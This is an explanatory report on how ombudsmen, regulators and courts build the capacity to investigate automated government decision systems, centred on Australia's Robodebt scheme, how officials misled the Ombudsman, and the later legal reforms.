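# How Non-Technical Oversight Bodies Build the Capacity to Investigate AI Systems

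## Who investigates algorithms and what an investigation requires

Governments use software to work out what a person is owed, choose which benefit claims to check and flag travellers at a border. Using software to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person is called automated decision-making. When such a system goes wrong, an ombudsman, audit office, privacy regulator or court usually has to find out what happened. Most of their staff trained in law, accounting or public administration, and few have written a program. A body's investigative capacity consists of the legal powers, people, methods and independence it needs to establish what a system does and whether that is lawful.

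Much of the public record on these investigations comes from four countries. In Australia, the welfare scheme known as Robodebt demanded money back from benefit recipients based on estimates of their income. A royal commission later found that some officials had behaved in ways designed to mislead the Ombudsman, as attorney-general Mark Dreyfus recalled when parliament tightened the law. In the Netherlands, the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents claiming childcare benefits as fraudsters, and it used a risk-scoring model to select some of the claims for checking. In France, the family benefits fund scores households to help decide whom to check, and campaigners had to press for the source code. In the United Kingdom, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, using evidence from faulty accounting software called Horizon. None of these cases involved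 anything like the AI models that companies sell in 2026, which limits how directly their lessons apply to those models.

### The bodies and their powers

Seven kinds of body appear in the record. Their powers differ from country to country, so the table gives only the usual pattern.

| Body | What starts an investigation | What it can compel | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ombudsman**: independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies | A complaint; in many countries also the ombudsman's own initiative | Documents, written answers, interviews | Usually nothing; it recommends |
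| **Audit office**: examines government spending and performance for a parliament or council | Its own work programme, sometimes a request from parliament | Government records, often entry to premises | Usually nothing; it reports |
| **Inspector general**: investigates waste, abuse and failure inside a department or city administration | A tip, a request or its own initiative | Records of its own administration, often staff interviews | Usually nothing; it recommends, and refers suspected crimes to prosecutors |
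| **Data protection authority**: regulator that enforces privacy law | A complaint, a press report or its own initiative | Information, personal data, access to premises and equipment | Changes to a system, a ban, usually a fine |
| **Equality body**: public institution that handles discrimination complaints | A complaint; for some bodies also their own initiative | Usually information from the parties | Often nothing binding; it gives an opinion |
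| **Court** | A case that somebody brings | Documents and sworn evidence | Cancellation of a decision, compensation |
| **Royal commission**: temporary inquiry that a government appoints to examine one matter | The government's appointment | Documents and sworn testimony | Nothing; it makes findings and recommendations |

As a rule, only data protection authorities and courts can make an organisation change or stop a system. Other bodies rely on publicity and on somebody with more authority taking an interest. If an Australian agency ignores recommendations from the national ombudsman, known as the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the office can do little more than write to the prime minister and then send a report to both houses of parliament.

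Its powers to obtain information are much stronger. It can demand documents and written answers, question witnesses under oath and enter an agency's offices. A witness cannot refuse to answer on the grounds that the answer would be incriminating or would reveal legal advice to a department, although prosecutors can then make very little use of that answer against the witness. The main gap is that the attorney-general can block access to some information, including cabinet deliberations, by certifying that disclosure would harm the public interest.

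The Parliament of Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* (2025) gave investigators remote access to an agency's electronic records and made it an offence to deny them reasonable facilities and assistance. Fletcher (2024), then an opposition member of parliament, compared the proposed access power with one that the auditor-general already held. The Act also obliged officials to use their "best endeavours" to help investigators. A Senate committee noted in the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* that the earlier law contained no such duty. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*, the duty may mean lending an investigator one of the agency's own devices, or sending relevant information that the Ombudsman did not ask for. Such unrequested information is very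 useful when investigating software, because an outsider seldom knows which documents exist.

Under the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the UK data protection regulator can demand any information it needs, carry out audits and get access to data-processing equipment. It can then order changes, ban the processing or impose a fine. The Dutch and French data protection authorities have the same investigative powers under *Section 2 Competence, tasks and powers* of the original EU regulation. These powers cover only systems that process personal data, but systems that make decisions about people nearly always do.

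The UK government's *Data Use and Access Act factsheet* lists two newer powers that should help a regulator short of engineers. The regulator can make an organisation commission and pay for a report to assist an investigation, and it can require a person to attend an interview. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced these powers in February in its *Statement on the commencement of the Data Use and Access Act* (2026). By June, in *One year on* (2026), it had promised to use them "where necessary for the most serious cases". The ICO held the powers until an Information Commission replaced it in September 2026.

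English courts can also rely on the duty of candour. In judicial review, the procedure for testing whether a public body acted lawfully, the parties must give the court full and accurate information, including any explanation needed to avoid misleading anyone. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of York, distinguishes this duty from merely handing over documents. A department could disclose a thousand pages about a scoring tool without enabling a judge to understand how it works.

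An oversight body that relies on complaints can miss problems with automated decisions, because some people never learn that software made the decision about them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, can also act on press reports or on its own initiative (EDPS, 2021). Australia's Ombudsman can likewise open an "own-motion" investigation without a complaint. The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman lacks that power, according to a document that Alshehri quotes, and Alshehri found no automated decision that a UK ombudsman had investigated. The lack of this power may be part of the reason, but it can hardly be the whole reason, since affected people do bring such cases to courts and tribunals.

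### Three kinds of system

A *fixed rule* is an instruction that a person wrote and that software applies to every case in the same way. Robodebt's income averaging, for example, spread a year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights to infer income that a person had not reported. An investigator who has the rule and a case file can redo the calculation by hand and see how the software reached its result, though the rule itself may be unfair or illegal.

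A *risk-scoring model* gives each person or case a number that officials use to choose whom to check. Its developers usually start from past cases with known results and use a statistical procedure to find which characteristics were associated with error or fraud, so nobody decides as a matter of policy how many points each characteristic is worth. The past cases also reflect how inspectors chose and carried out their checks. If they looked harder at one group, they found more errors there, and the model may flag that group for more checks. An investigator therefore needs to know where the past cases came from and what score triggers a check, as well as the formula itself.

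A *general-purpose AI model* can attempt many kinds of task, such as summarising a file, writing a program or operating other software, depending on the instruction a user types. Its developers train it on enormous collections of text and other material. The most capable of these models at a given time are called frontier AI, and only a few companies build them. Such a model consists of billions of numbers or more, and an investigator cannot tell what it will do next by reading them. It can also give different answers to the same request.

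Testing learned systems is useful but has limits. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four UK regulators, points out that nobody can try every possible input, so there is always a risk of unforeseen behaviour. It adds that developers often retrain a model on new data, sometimes daily, after which the old test results may no longer hold. An investigator who arrives a year after the harm may therefore find that the version in use at the time no longer exists.

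Software is also usually only one part of a decision. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum uses the term "decision architecture" for the surrounding process, including any human review. If a caseworker is supposed to look at every flagged claim but approves them all in seconds, the office is partly at fault, and inspecting the model will not reveal this.

### Four questions and their evidence

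An investigator can ask whether a system is lawful, whether it does what its owner says, whether it is accurate, and whom it affects. These questions require different evidence, but people often conflate them, usually by asking whether the algorithm is "biased" or "works".

Investigators can often judge whether a system is lawful without examining its code. With income averaging, for example, a lawyer with a truthful description of the method can determine from the statute whether the government was allowed to base a debt on an estimate. The same goes for whether an agency had the authority to automate a decision, or whether it gave people adequate reasons. Code becomes relevant when the legal answer depends on a hidden fact, such as whether a model uses nationality, or when the investigator has grounds to doubt the description.

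To check what an owner says about a system, an investigator needs a specific claim and evidence to compare it with. Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of Trivago, a hotel-comparison site, and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. Design documents are a natural place to start, but they are only evidence of what the system's designers intended. To learn what the system does, an investigator has to run it, read the code or trace real cases through it.

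Investigators can learn almost nothing about a system's accuracy from its code, because a program can carry out its instructions perfectly and still be wrong about people. They need to compare the system's outputs with what was later established to be true. The news organisation ProPublica did this for COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, by comparing its predictions with what happened over two years. For fraud checks, the usual measure is the hit rate, the share of checked cases in which an error or abuse is confirmed. The hit rate doesn't count errors in the cases that the system passed over, and nobody knows how many there were unless the agency also checked some of those cases at random.

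To find out whom a system affects, an investigator needs data on everyone it processed, including the people it did not select. The basic measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that the system selects for checking. Calculating this rate by nationality or sex requires records of nationality or sex, which the agency may not hold. Alshehri quotes an expert witness in litigation over police facial recognition in Wales who could not say whether the system had a discriminatory impact because they did not have access to the datasets. Outsiders can sometimes work around a lack of access to data. For example, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority created digital avatars to find out whether children were seeing gambling advertisements online.

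The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum sorts audits into three types that roughly match these questions. A *governance audit* examines policies, documentation and human oversight, and bears mostly on lawfulness. An *empirical audit* measures inputs and outputs to assess accuracy and effects. A *technical audit* examines the data, the source code or the method. Empirical audits can show that something is wrong but generally not why, so the regulators suggest them as a possible first step before a technical audit. That order seems right for a body with little money, since it avoids paying a programmer to explain a disparity that nobody has yet measured.

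A system that does well on one of these questions can still fail another. For example, an accurate model can rely on data that the agency had no right to use, or a lawful rule can produce wrong results for half the people it applies to.

### The parts of investigative capacity

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman own motion investigations* (2021) describes how an ordinary investigation runs. Staff first decide its purpose and scope, and which laws, policies or standards they will assess the agency against. They then request documents and meet officials, and they may visit the site or ask for a sample of live cases. If the Ombudsman decides to write a report, the agency sees a draft and can point out factual errors.

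Software makes each of those steps harder. Somebody has to turn a statute into a legal test that a system can pass or fail. Officials have to answer questions truthfully, but they may not know the answers if a contractor built the system. Where their answers fall short, the investigator must work out from files and databases what the software did, including in versions the agency has since replaced. Testing for accuracy or discrimination requires statistical measurement. Some questions also require access to the code and its documentation, and somebody who can read them.

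That person may be a permanent employee, a specialist on loan from another body or, in court, an expert witness. A body that expects to examine many systems also needs a standard audit procedure, so that each team does not have to devise its own. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum found in 2022 that algorithm auditing had no standard rules outside heavily regulated fields such as aviation and health. It concluded that an audit without agreed standards can offer advice but no assurance.

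Independence is the least technical requirement of an investigation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman takes no direction from the government on own-motion investigations and chooses what to examine and how. But the office also shares its early thinking with the agency so that the final report contains "no surprises". This cooperative method suits an honest agency with a bad system, but is much weaker against an agency with something to hide, because early notice of the findings gives it time to prepare a defence.

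### What gets in the way

Alshehri's thesis is the fullest attempt to classify the obstacles in the UK. It covers courts, tribunals and ombudsmen, and draws on 53 documents: government reports, judgments, expert evidence, judges' public statements and publications from research and campaign groups, along with some videos and podcasts. Alshehri searched them for terms such as "black box", "disclosure" and "expertise", coded the relevant passages by hand and grouped the sixteen codes into three themes.

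*Lack of transparency* covers missing explanations, refused or late disclosure, and limited access to information. The *regulatory gap* includes unclear law, uncertainty about who is responsible, weak redress, and the three-month limit for bringing a judicial review. The *expertise gap* means that reviewers cannot assess technical evidence themselves and face delay and expense when they have to bring in outsiders. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge whom Alshehri cites, has spoken of "technical illiteracy" in the courts.

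About 90% of the selected passages mention lack of transparency, but that figure is weaker than it looks because Alshehri kept only documents that discussed difficulties of review, and "transparency" was one of the search terms. The count measures what people write about, which may differ from what most often defeats an investigation. Elsewhere in the thesis, Alshehri calls lack of expertise the most common issue in judicial review, which is hard to reconcile with the 90% figure. Alshehri interviewed no judges, partly because of the pandemic, and acknowledges that judges rarely assess their own technical limits in a judgment, so written sources would tend to understate the expertise gap. The three categories are useful as a checklist, but the evidence is not enough to rank them.

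The transparency category also combines two problems with different remedies. Alshehri's code for it includes both "black box" systems, which nobody can easily explain, and commercial sensitivity, where somebody prefers not to disclose information. Legal powers can deal with secrecy. A fixed rule is opaque only while its owner withholds it, and the same is largely true of a short scoring formula. But a regulator could obtain every file a company holds on a general-purpose model and still need skilled people and a good deal of testing to explain why the model produced a particular answer.

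## Getting truthful answers from an agency in the Robodebt case

Robodebt recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to Canberra Daily. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme in early 2017, and the government then used the Ombudsman's report to defend it. Technical difficulty explains little of what went wrong, because the software applied a rule that anyone could check with a calculator. The Ombudsman relied on officials for the facts, and some of those officials didn't want the facts known.

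### How averaging produced a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, and recipients report their earnings fortnight by fortnight. The tax office's figure covers a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the scheme used the yearly figure:

1. It took the person's employment income for the year from tax office data.
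2. It divided that income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the averaged amount with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the averaged amount was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person didn't show this, it demanded repayment.

The scheme went back to the tax year 2010–11, so some people had to find payslips that were more than five years old.

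This example simplifies the real benefit rules and uses round numbers. A person earns $26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights when they claim nothing. In the other 13 fortnights they have no work, claim benefits and correctly report zero income. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above $100.

| | 13 fortnights off benefits | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
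| Real earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Overpayment the system infers per fortnight | None, as there was no benefit | $450 |
| Real overpayment per fortnight | None | None |

The averaged earnings exceed $100 by $900, and the $450 is half of that excess. The system counts it 13 times and produces a debt of $5,850, although the true debt is zero. The law also provided for a 10 per cent recovery fee when someone had no reasonable excuse for failing to supply information, which could add another $585.

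Averaging can also miss a real debt. Under the same simplified rule, someone who is on benefits all year and earns $200 in half of the fortnights should lose $50 of their benefit in each of those, or $650 in total. Averaged over the year, the earnings are $100 a fortnight, and the person would lose nothing. Averaging is reliable only when earnings are steady.

Officials had averaged incomes before Robodebt, and the practice was not always unlawful. A government summary of the royal commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes the older use as rare and usually agreed with the recipient. Officials also had other information suggesting that the average was about right, such as the recipient's confirmation of a regular wage. Robodebt dispensed with that other information and used the average as evidence if a person didn't answer.

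### What the departments already knew

Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Human Services designed it and paid the benefits, while the Department of Social Services handled benefits policy and the legislation behind it.

In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services reviewed the proposal and advised that a debt calculated by averaging annual income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In the same year Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand. Just over 95% of them differed, according to the summary that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. That figure doesn't include the size or direction of the differences, and some may have been trivial. Even so, Human Services had a good reason not to send out bills based on averaging, because it knew the method nearly always gave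 a different answer from a proper calculation.

In February 2015 Human Services told the minister in a written brief that Social Services believed the scheme would need new legislation. By the time a cabinet committee approved the scheme in March, officials had removed every explicit reference to averaging from the proposal and added an assurance that the way the department assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services while officials were preparing that proposal.

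Two years later, officials gave the Ombudsman much the same assurance. They added that they used averaging only as a "last resort", when no other information was available. That may have been literally true, but averaging was still likely to be common. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond to the department.

### What the Ombudsman asked for

Complaints rose sharply in late 2016. On 22 December an investigator in the Ombudsman's office emailed Human Services and asked what thought it had given to the scheme's effect on the accuracy of debts. She also requested the relevant documents, including risk assessments and project records. A complete answer would have included the 2014 comparison, and if the Ombudsman's office had read it, the office could hardly have reached the conclusion on accuracy that it later published.

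On 6 January 2017 officials demonstrated the online system to the Ombudsman's staff and said that the method for raising debts was the same as before and that they had only automated the calculation. The staff's notes from the meeting include tasks to get the provision that the department believed allowed averaging and to ask the office's own lawyer how to interpret it. The office was therefore looking at the law before it formally opened its own-motion investigation, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) dates to 10 January.

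Human Services had no legal advice on the way the scheme used averaging, and its acting secretary asked for some on 6 January. The royal commission found that the secretary, Kathryn Campbell, had the work stopped because she was worried that the Ombudsman might discover the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Later in January, the department's chief lawyer recommended a legal review of the whole process and listed questions it might cover, including whether it was lawful to average without any other income information. The department did not commission the review.

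It did send the Ombudsman several legal opinions on 24 January, but these dealt with procedure. The Ombudsman's staff noticed that the opinions assumed a person was making each decision, and asked about this. After a meeting on 3 February, an official at Human Services recorded that the department was also to provide "any legal advices that the department thinks would be useful". That wording let the agency under investigation decide what was relevant, and its lawyers identified the same opinions again.

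On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services what authority there was for averaging and requested any legal advice on the subject, past or present.

Social Services had a new legal opinion ready. On 16 January one of its officials had called a departmental lawyer, who later recalled that the official wanted a legal basis for averaging as a last resort. That afternoon the lawyer emailed colleagues that "we can make an argument to support the position discussed". The lawyer received the written question two days later and answered yes on 24 January, but only "on a general basis", without knowing where the income information came from or what period it covered. The royal commission found that this advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

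The same lawyer pointed out that the Ombudsman's request also covered the 2014 advice. A policy official disagreed, saying the Ombudsman wanted to know only about averaging as a last resort, so the older advice was outside the request. The lawyer's manager replied that the purpose of a request did not justify narrowing its plain words. The lawyer also explained that the request was informal, and that if the Ombudsman issued a formal notice, the department would have very few grounds for withholding anything. The policy staff agreed and drafted a reply enclosing both the 2014 and the 2017 advice. But the reply the department sent on 23 February, which deputy secretary Serena Wilson had cleared, enclosed only the 2017 advice.

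The Ombudsman's office asked again the next day. Human Services had already given it the February 2015 brief to the minister, which mentioned that Social Services had wanted new legislation. The office quoted that passage and asked for the advice behind it, along with any related notes and emails. This was a good approach because it used one department's documents to check what the other had disclosed.

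Social Services sent the 2014 advice on 1 March and said it concerned an early version of the proposal. The department said that Human Services had then adjusted the process, and that averaging now applied only where no other information was available. It said it was therefore satisfied that the system was lawful.

The royal commission found that no such adjustment had taken place and that the 2014 advice was about essentially the same scheme the government later introduced. The instructions the lawyers received in 2014 would have shown this. In the commission's view, leaving them out was deliberate and Wilson took part in the decision.

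On the evening of 28 February, the draft explanation said it was "unclear" whether Social Services had misunderstood the proposal in 2014 or Human Services had changed it later. By the next morning, the draft stated as a fact that Human Services had made adjustments. The official responsible for the draft had no personal knowledge of what had happened. Catherine Halbert, the manager who asked for the change, had taken over the subject only shortly before Christmas and relied on a colleague who had thrown away his notebooks and was working mainly from memory.

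The royal commission concluded that Halbert had knowingly misled the Ombudsman, or had at least taken part in conduct with that effect. The National Anti-Corruption Commission interviewed or examined more than 40 people about the scheme. It found that Halbert had not acted corruptly, but that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It made these findings on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard of proof than criminal courts apply.

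The false explanation may have passed through several people who believed it, so judging the honesty of whoever signed the email would not have been enough. The Ombudsman needed to see the documents from 2014, especially the instructions to the lawyers, and speak to the people who had been there.

### What the Ombudsman published

By 1 March the Ombudsman had one legal opinion against averaging, one vaguely in favour, and an unsupported explanation reconciling them. The office was also writing its report with help from Human Services.

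The Ombudsman's staff had sent the department an outline on 30 January. An official there called it a "great opportunity to effectively co-write the report" in a message to colleagues. He expected the Ombudsman's office to copy and paste wording the department supplied, because the office was short of time. Another senior official set the goal of getting the Ombudsman to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) recounts that Jason McNamara, a former Human Services official, later admitted to the royal commission that he had been trying to influence the Ombudsman.

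One draft of the Ombudsman's report included questions about whether the scheme was legal, but the final version, published on 10 April, did not. The Ombudsman made eight recommendations and criticised the scheme's fairness, its transparency and an online system that people found hard to use. But the office said it was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made the decision.

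That qualification makes the conclusion almost meaningless. The $5,850 debt in the example above is accurate in this sense, because the department knew only the yearly income and divided it correctly. The office had examined the scheme's business rules, the written logic that the software followed, but those rules could not show whether the person had really earned the money.

To measure the debts' accuracy, the office could have picked a few dozen finished debts at random, obtained payslips or bank statements, and recalculated the amounts. This would have taken some persistence but no programming. The correspondence that the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces includes the office's questions about what the department had done about accuracy, but no request for such a test and no sign that the office measured accuracy itself.

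The report's silence about the law was just as harmful. The Canberra Times quotes the royal commission's view that the report gave Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy" and did "more harm than good", because the scheme's supporters could use it to deflect criticism. Readers could easily take the silence for approval. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission says the 2017 investigation determined that the scheme was consistent with legislative requirements.

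### How other bodies reached a different answer

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge government decisions, including these debts, had already rejected the method when the report came out. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, decided the case of a woman whom the department had billed $7,452 based on averaged income. She had told the tribunal that at times she had not worked at all.

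Carney held that averaging did not prove that the woman owed anything, or how much, partly for lack of evidence and partly because of "simple mathematics". A mismatch with tax data could at most justify further inquiries. The department had to make those inquiries and prove the debt, and the woman did not have to disprove it.

The department's lawyers found no legal error in the decision and advised against an appeal. They thought the tribunal's next level would not decide differently. By 19 April officials had counted ten decisions setting aside debts from the online system, though averaging may not have been the reason for all of them. One official concluded, "If we aren't appealing then we are accepting the decision is correct". The department cancelled or recalculated individual debts as the tribunal directed, but kept averaging other people's incomes.

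It could do this because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions and each one settled only a single case. The tribunal's members also were not unanimous, since one had accepted averaging in some cases where payroll records could not be obtained. But if the department thought Carney was wrong, it could have appealed and obtained a ruling with wider authority. By not appealing, it avoided the risk of losing in public. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level social security decisions that involve significant legal conclusions.

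The matter remained unsettled for more than two years. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, who gives the Australian government its most authoritative legal advice, concluded that aspects of income averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

That month the Federal Court also resolved Deanna Amato's challenge to her own debt. The government conceded, so the court declared the debt invalid by consent. According to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the court's finding brought the scheme to an end in 2020. That year the government also settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Carney, the Solicitor-General and the court did not need to read any code.

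The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, set out to establish who had known what. Its powers were somewhat similar to the Ombudsman's, but it used them far more. It issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, received over 958,000 documents, and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. A Senate committee noted in the Parliament of Australia's report on the later reforms that the Ombudsman's office had issued no formal notices in its Robodebt investigations. The office only made requests, which could be ignored without legal penalty.

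Compulsory testimony was less useful to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme than one might expect, because witnesses forgot things or gave accounts that the commission didn't believe. A summary of the inquiry explains that the commission had to quote emails and briefs at length because it had so little direct evidence of what happened. The emails were harder to dispute because officials had written them before they knew investigators would read them.

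Compelling people to answer can also make it harder to prosecute them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because some of their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

### Why the investigation failed

Lack of technical skill is the least convincing explanation. The Ombudsman's staff understood averaging, asked which law allowed it and noticed that the department's legal advice had overlooked automation. A software engineer would have confirmed that the program divided by 26 correctly. The office did make one methodological mistake, which a statistician or an experienced auditor might have caught. It assumed that a debt was accurate if the program had calculated it as designed. But the doubts about legality did not depend on catching that mistake.

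Deception explains much more. Two departments, in the words of the royal commission, "acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office". If Social Services had admitted that nobody had ever answered the objection from 2014, the Ombudsman would have found it very difficult to publish a report without discussing it. (The Dutch data protection authority would also complain of being misled, by the tax administration in the childcare benefits case.)

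Deception is only part of the explanation, because the office lacked resolve as well as information. It had the 2014 advice for more than a month before it published its report, and its staff doubted what the department had told them. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman at the time, told the royal commission he had shared those doubts and should have referred the department to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The office could also have issued a formal notice for the 2014 instructions, or kept the passage on legality in the report.

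Groves (2025), in *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, accepts that the Ombudsman's office deserved strong criticism but asks whether its failure to question the scheme's legal basis publicly was a mistake it was entitled to make. This argument has some merit. Only a court can settle what a statute means, and the department responsible for the legislation had given a written assurance that the scheme complied. An ombudsman who publicly calls a large programme unlawful and turns out to be wrong will also find it harder to persuade agencies in future.

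But short of declaring the scheme unlawful, the office could have reported that the government's own lawyers had given advice that was hard to reconcile, and recommended that the government obtain an authoritative opinion. The confidentiality that Social Services claimed for its legal advice might have limited how much detail the office could print, but it would hardly have prevented the recommendation. The royal commission took a similar view, holding that Glenn's failure to get the question resolved "should not have prevented him" from including the draft passage.

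Groves's subtitle also raises the possibility of regulatory capture, in which a watchdog comes to serve the interests of the body it watches. The Ombudsman's office and Human Services worked closely together. The department expected the office's staff to work from one of its buildings and to discuss problems with it early, and the office let the department suggest wording before the fieldwork was finished. The department could argue for removing whole subjects as well as correct factual errors, and it had far more people and time to spend on the text than the office did.

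Still, "capture" seems too strong, because staff loyal to the department would not have sent the second request to Social Services or drafted a passage questioning the scheme's legality. The close relationship gave officials a way to press for changes, but those changes needed the acting Ombudsman's agreement. The department's deception and the office's lack of resolve together explain most of the failure. Either one alone might not have been enough, since the office would have received a clear answer from an honest department, and would have published its doubts without one if it had been bolder.

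### What changed in the law

The royal commission made five recommendations about the Ombudsman:

- Agency heads and their staff should have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to assist an investigation.
- The Ombudsman should have the auditor-general's power to demand reasonable facilities when examining an agency's records.
- An agency's legal division should oversee its responses to own-motion investigations.
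- The Ombudsman should keep a log of communications with the agency during such investigations.
- The Ombudsman should be able to refer questions to the new tribunal that was about to replace the Administrative Appeals Tribunal.

It also recommended that the government make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts and consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

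The 2025 Act put the first two of the five into law from 15 February that year, as the Australian Public Service Commission confirms. The duty to assist is wider than the royal commission proposed, because it covers all of the Ombudsman's functions, including preliminary inquiries and checks on whether an agency has carried out earlier recommendations. The Act sets no fine for a breach, but an official who fails to assist may face discipline under the public service's code of conduct.

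Matthew Groves told the Senate committee that the duty might encourage officials to look beyond the literal words of a request and consider whether they should mention anything more. In 2017 a policy official at Social Services had instead looked beyond the literal words for a reason to send less.

The power of remote access has more conditions. Under the Parliament of Australia's Act, investigators must first give written notice of their intention to use it and the period of access. An agency head who denies them reasonable facilities faces a modest fine of at most 10 penalty units. The agency has a defence if access would create an unacceptable security risk, but investigators can still inspect the records in person. The power also covers contractors that provide services for an agency, which is useful when an outside company holds a system's records.

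The government's explanatory memorandum for the bill anticipated that agencies would partition their systems so that investigators could reach only relevant information. While the bill was before parliament, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, objected that his office, not the agencies, needed to decide what was relevant. The Senate committee recommended that the government consider clarifying the memorandum. Anderson had the better argument, because if an agency chooses what investigators can see, remote access is not much different from the requests that failed in 2017.

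The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations because it thought the reforms following the royal commission should be enough to prevent the same kind of corruption. Those reforms should make it harder to hide a document. But Anderson expects his office to use remote access only when necessary, and an investigator still has to suspect that something is missing before searching for it. In 2017 the Ombudsman's staff suspected that something was missing, but the office never used the formal powers it already had.

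## How ombudsmen have tested automated decisions since Robodebt

Since Robodebt, the Commonwealth Ombudsman has investigated software that cancelled unemployment payments, software that cancelled a visa, and a tool that sets how much home care older people receive. The Ombudsman's main method requires a lawyer but no programmer. Investigators list everything the law requires somebody to decide before a person loses a payment or a visa. They then find out what officials and software do at each point, and look for any required step that nobody carries out.

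This comparison depends on an accurate description of the system, which the office failed to get in 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Work Practice Manual*, an internal staff guide, contains some useful precautions. Staff send the agency formal requests for information. They may meet officials before an investigation starts, but must not let them influence its scope. They can exclude managers from interviews with junior employees if the managers' presence might make the answers less frank. The agency receives the draft report as an uneditable PDF and may only point out factual errors and respond to recommendations. These rules would have made it harder for the officials who hoped to "co-write" the 2017 report, but an agency can still present an unwelcome finding as a factual error.

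### The missing step in the Targeted Compliance Framework

Australians on unemployment benefits usually have to apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks, known as mutual obligations. Since 2018 the government has enforced these through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which runs mostly on a large automated system. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on penalties.

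A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit point. After five demerits and two reviews of whether the tasks are within the person's abilities, they can enter the "penalty zone". There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks. The third cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, an official who found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse had to impose the penalty. Parliament then changed the law's "must" to "may". For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon had still failed to comply, but the official could now decide that cancelling their payment made no sense.

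The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published in August, compares the amended law with what the agencies did. The comparison comes down to four steps:

| What the law required from April 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the person has persistently failed to meet their obligations | A third failure in the penalty zone brought the case to Services Australia |
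| Decide whether the person has a reasonable excuse | An official considered this and recorded the answer |
| Decide whether cancellation is the right response | Nobody considered this |
| Cancel the payment if it is | The software cancelled it as soon as the official recorded a failure without an excuse |

In these cases, neither a person nor a program had considered whether cancellation was appropriate. A check for human involvement would have missed this, because an official had made a real judgement about the excuse each time. Automation was not illegal in itself, because the law lets DEWR's secretary use computer programs to make decisions. The Ombudsman acknowledges in its guidance that courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, but that didn't matter here because the discretion over cancellation was never exercised.

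The office concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. The 985 cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024 affected 964 people. Another 45 people lost payments automatically under a different provision after the secretary decided to pause cancellations.

The evidence was mostly written answers, emails and the documents that accompanied the bill. Both agencies told investigators that they had not changed their procedures or the software that supported cancellations. This was nearly conclusive, because Parliament had added a decision that the existing procedures and software did not provide for.

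DEWR said the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice. The bill's explanatory memorandum partly supports this, since it says no changes to processes were expected. But it also describes a power to withhold a penalty that is "otherwise not the appropriate response", which is much wider than officials' practice at the time. DEWR's argument helps explain the mistake but is a weaker defence of the cancellations, because the agencies had to apply the words Parliament passed.

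The emails show that the agencies came close to noticing the problem. In April 2021 Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes and that, as it understood the discussion, Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. Services Australia could not produce any record of how it reached that view. Inside DEWR, the policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment would do.

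DEWR also said it had consulted other departments but supplied no evidence, and the Ombudsman reported that it could not confirm what those departments had known. Disclosing that uncertainty was a clear improvement on 2017, when the Ombudsman left its doubts about the law out of the final report.

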